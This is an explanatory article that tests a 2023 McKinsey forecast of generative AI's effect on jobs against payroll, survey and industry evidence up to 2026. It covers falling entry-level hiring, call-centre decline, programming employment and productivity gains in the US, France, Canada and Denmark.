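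Organizations that are slow to change delay job losses but don't rule them out. The 2023 claim covers only the period to 2030, so it could come true because employers were slow, even if AI later replaced many of the same professionals. McCrory does not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by mid-2027, but Amodei could still be right that it will rise, even if he is wrong about when. The three scenarios in Korinek and colleagues' model barely differ before 2028, and all of them would produce a calm job market in 2026.

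## What has happened to these jobs since 2023?

The 2023 forecast covers 2022 to 2030, so 2026 is its midpoint. Ellingrud and colleagues gave no figures for the years in between, but assuming each change happens evenly over the eight years gives a rough benchmark for each.

| Category | Forecast for 2030 | Steady path to 2025 | Steady path to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM professionals | +23% | +8.1% | +10.9% |
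| Creatives and arts management | +11% | +4.0% | +5.4% |
| Business and legal professionals | +7% | +2.6% | +3.4% |
| Education and workforce training | +3% | +1.1% | +1.5% |
| Customer service and sales | −13% | −5.1% | −6.7% |
| Office support | −18% | −7.2% | −9.4% |

It is a rough measure. Companies often adopt a new technology slowly at first and faster later, so office support jobs could be down by only 3 or 4 percent today and still fall 18 percent by 2030. MGI's categories also differ from official ones, and one occupation cannot represent a whole category. MGI expected paralegals to decline within a growing business and legal group, so a fall in their numbers would not contradict the forecast. Factors other than AI also affected hiring. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

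### Payrolls up to mid-2026

Some of the most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll records of ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models.

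Employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread job displacement, and the figures show nothing like the collapse of white-collar work that Amodei warned of. But they don't confirm that professional jobs are growing as forecast, because the more exposed occupations include both software developers and clerical workers such as bookkeeping clerks and receptionists, and Ellingrud and colleagues expected clerical work to shrink.

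Lawyers complicate the comparison. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list them among jobs that have relatively low exposure and depend on human interaction, but MGI expected generative AI to raise automation more for lawyers and judges than for any other group. Findings about "exposed" jobs may therefore be weak evidence about law.

### Fewer beginners

The figures are much worse for people aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a gap of 15 percent in July 2025. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in those same exposed occupations rose by about 10 percent.

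The gap opened because employers hired fewer beginners. The rate at which young people left or lost exposed jobs fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed jobs. That fits the argument that AI keeps newcomers out of a profession before it displaces anyone already working in it.

Customer service shows the same split by age. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that employment there held fairly steady or grew for older workers but fell for young workers. MGI had expected losses in customer service but not in software development, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a substantial decline in employment among early-career workers.

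Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared augmentation with displacement, using Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude to distinguish requests that hand over a task from requests for help with one. Employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common (roughly a typical difference between occupations). Requests for help had no clear relationship with employment in that age group, but were associated with growth about 2 points higher for workers aged 41 to 49. AI may therefore already be having both of the effects Ellingrud compares, displacing young workers and helping older ones through augmentation.

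Generative AI has hardly affected base pay, which has followed similar trends across age groups and levels of exposure to the technology. However, the payroll figures leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid professions.

### What else could explain the gap

Critics quickly challenged the first version of the study, which appeared in August 2025. Economists at Google attributed its findings to interest rates (Fortune, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since tested that explanation and several others. The table compares employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, after adjusting for other differences between the occupations.

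| Differences allowed for | Gap in growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap on this measure, and remote work explains only a little. Controlling for education halves the gap. With all three controls, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gap of zero.

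Payroll records cannot show whether the education result reflects AI or something else. If AI is best at the formal knowledge people learn at college, then adjusting for degrees removes part of AI's own effect, and 18 points is the better estimate. If young graduates were struggling for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the better estimate is closer to 9.

Overhiring deserves more weight than interest rates. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic rise. But relative employment was back to normal by November 2022 and kept falling for more than three years, which a simple correction would not explain. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or computer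 occupations.

A more serious reservation is that ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, a government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was only about 2 points from 2022 to 2024, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The gap in ADP's data for a similar period was 13 points. The two sources have close results for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap above 20 points. Their results differ most for education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers did better than others in the survey, though a change in how the Census Bureau weights responses accounts for part of that.

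The weakness in entry-level hiring looks real in the industries where many of Ellingrud's business and technical professionals work, but 19 percent is not a reliable figure for the whole country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the weakness.

### France and Canada

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a study for the Banque de France. Since the end of 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations whose tasks generative AI can more easily perform or assist. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the loss at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported a 28 percent fall in junior hiring in office occupations.

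Yet total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms, possibly because contract terminations have fallen too. When fewer people leave a firm, it needs fewer recruits to stay the same size, so young applicants lose out even though the firm wants as many workers as before. That would not by itself explain why hiring fell further in exposed occupations. Those occupations are also the easiest to do from home, as Journal du Net points out, so the effects of remote work are as hard to separate from those of AI in France as in the United States.

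The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's overall effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI remains modest.

Canadian evidence is more favorable to Ellingrud's claim. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. According to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, the agency later found that young people's hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a general slowdown. The slowdown could still hide a smaller effect of AI.

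The Bank of Canada's findings are closer to the American pattern. Unemployed people in highly exposed occupations have had more trouble finding work than those in less exposed ones, while workers in both groups have continued to lose or leave jobs at about the same rate. But the bank measures the change from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so its comparison includes the whole pandemic.

### Programming and the arts

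Programming gives the clearest reason to doubt the STEM forecast. According to Insee (2026), France's national statistics institute, industry figures suggest that employment in computer programming began to fall about two years ago in both the United States and France. The decline appears to have mostly affected young people entering the field. Over the same period, the industry's value added (its output minus what it buys from other firms) has been rising.

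Output per worker has therefore risen, as Ellingrud and colleagues expected, but customers have not bought enough extra software to keep everyone employed. AI may not be the main cause of the job losses, since programming firms were among those that had expanded fastest before 2023. The industry is also narrower than MGI's STEM category, which includes engineers as well as developers at banks and hospitals. Still, MGI's projection implies that the category should be about 11 percent larger by now, which is harder to believe when its best-known industry is not hiring.

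The evidence is thinner for creative work. In a study by Statistics Canada and the Canadian government's heritage department, Mehdi, Lesica and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of slower job growth in certain cultural industries since late 2022. They could not tell whether AI, older trends or other economic pressures were responsible. They also judged that jobs in these industries have greater potential for augmentation. The 2023 forecast allowed for slower growth, but the study provides little evidence about writers or illustrators in particular.

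### Customer service moves and shrinks

Customer service employment was expected to shrink, and worldwide it has begun to. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, put the number of call center workers 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. In the company's 70 quarterly readings going back to 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the eight most recent.

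The figure is close to the 5.1 percent fall that MGI's forecast implies by 2025 if jobs decline at a steady rate, but that forecast covered American jobs and included sales staff. The timing gives some support to AI as a cause. In middle-income countries, call centers grew in step with other office and administrative jobs until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or declined while the rest of white-collar work, which a general slump would also have hit, kept growing. The comparison can't rule out causes specific to call centers, such as clients bringing work back in-house.

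Outsourcing in two countries shows how much those causes can matter. Jamaica's outsourcing industry has lost a third of its jobs in two years, leaving about 40,000. The new head of its trade association blamed low productivity, a shortage of workers and Hurricane Melissa, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026). In the Philippines, outsourcing is still growing and employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). But young people there are also finding it harder to get a first job.

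AI may even help some of these countries. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that better translation makes it easier to trade labor across borders. If so, an American customer service job could disappear because AI made a worker abroad a better substitute. In MGI's forecast, that would count as a fall in American demand even if no machine took over the work.

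Ellingrud hoped that displaced workers would move into better jobs. Revelio Labs found that only 10.8 percent of call center workers who changed jobs in the middle-income countries it studied moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half moved into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less money.

### Productivity and the time it frees

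The other half of the claim is that AI would make professionals better at their jobs. Most French companies that use generative AI have yet to report a gain in productivity. Genre and Parpais (2026) analyzed a Banque de France survey of firms with at least 20 employees, conducted between February and April 2026. About two-thirds used generative AI, and 31 percent of those, or roughly one in five of all firms surveyed, said they had already seen productivity gains. The survey leaves out schools and banks. Its answers are managers' impressions, but managers who have paid for a tool have little reason to understate its benefits.

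*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, is one of the few studies that track what happens to the saved hours. In late 2023 and 2024, the two economists surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including software developers, legal professionals, accountants, journalists and teachers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. AI chatbot users saved an average of about 3 percent of their working time, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1 percent.

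Their study can separate AI from other causes better than most, because they compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbots with similar workers whose employers did not. Its weakness is that the surveys predate the wide use of AI agents, which can save far more time than a chatbot.

Most of the Danish workers who saved time said they spent it on other work tasks, and few took longer breaks. Humlum and Vestergaard did not establish whether those tasks were worth more than the ones AI had taken over. About 8 percent of workers also reported new tasks because of AI. Some teachers, for example, had to check whether students had used ChatGPT to do their homework. Ellingrud and colleagues had expected teachers to gain time for their students.
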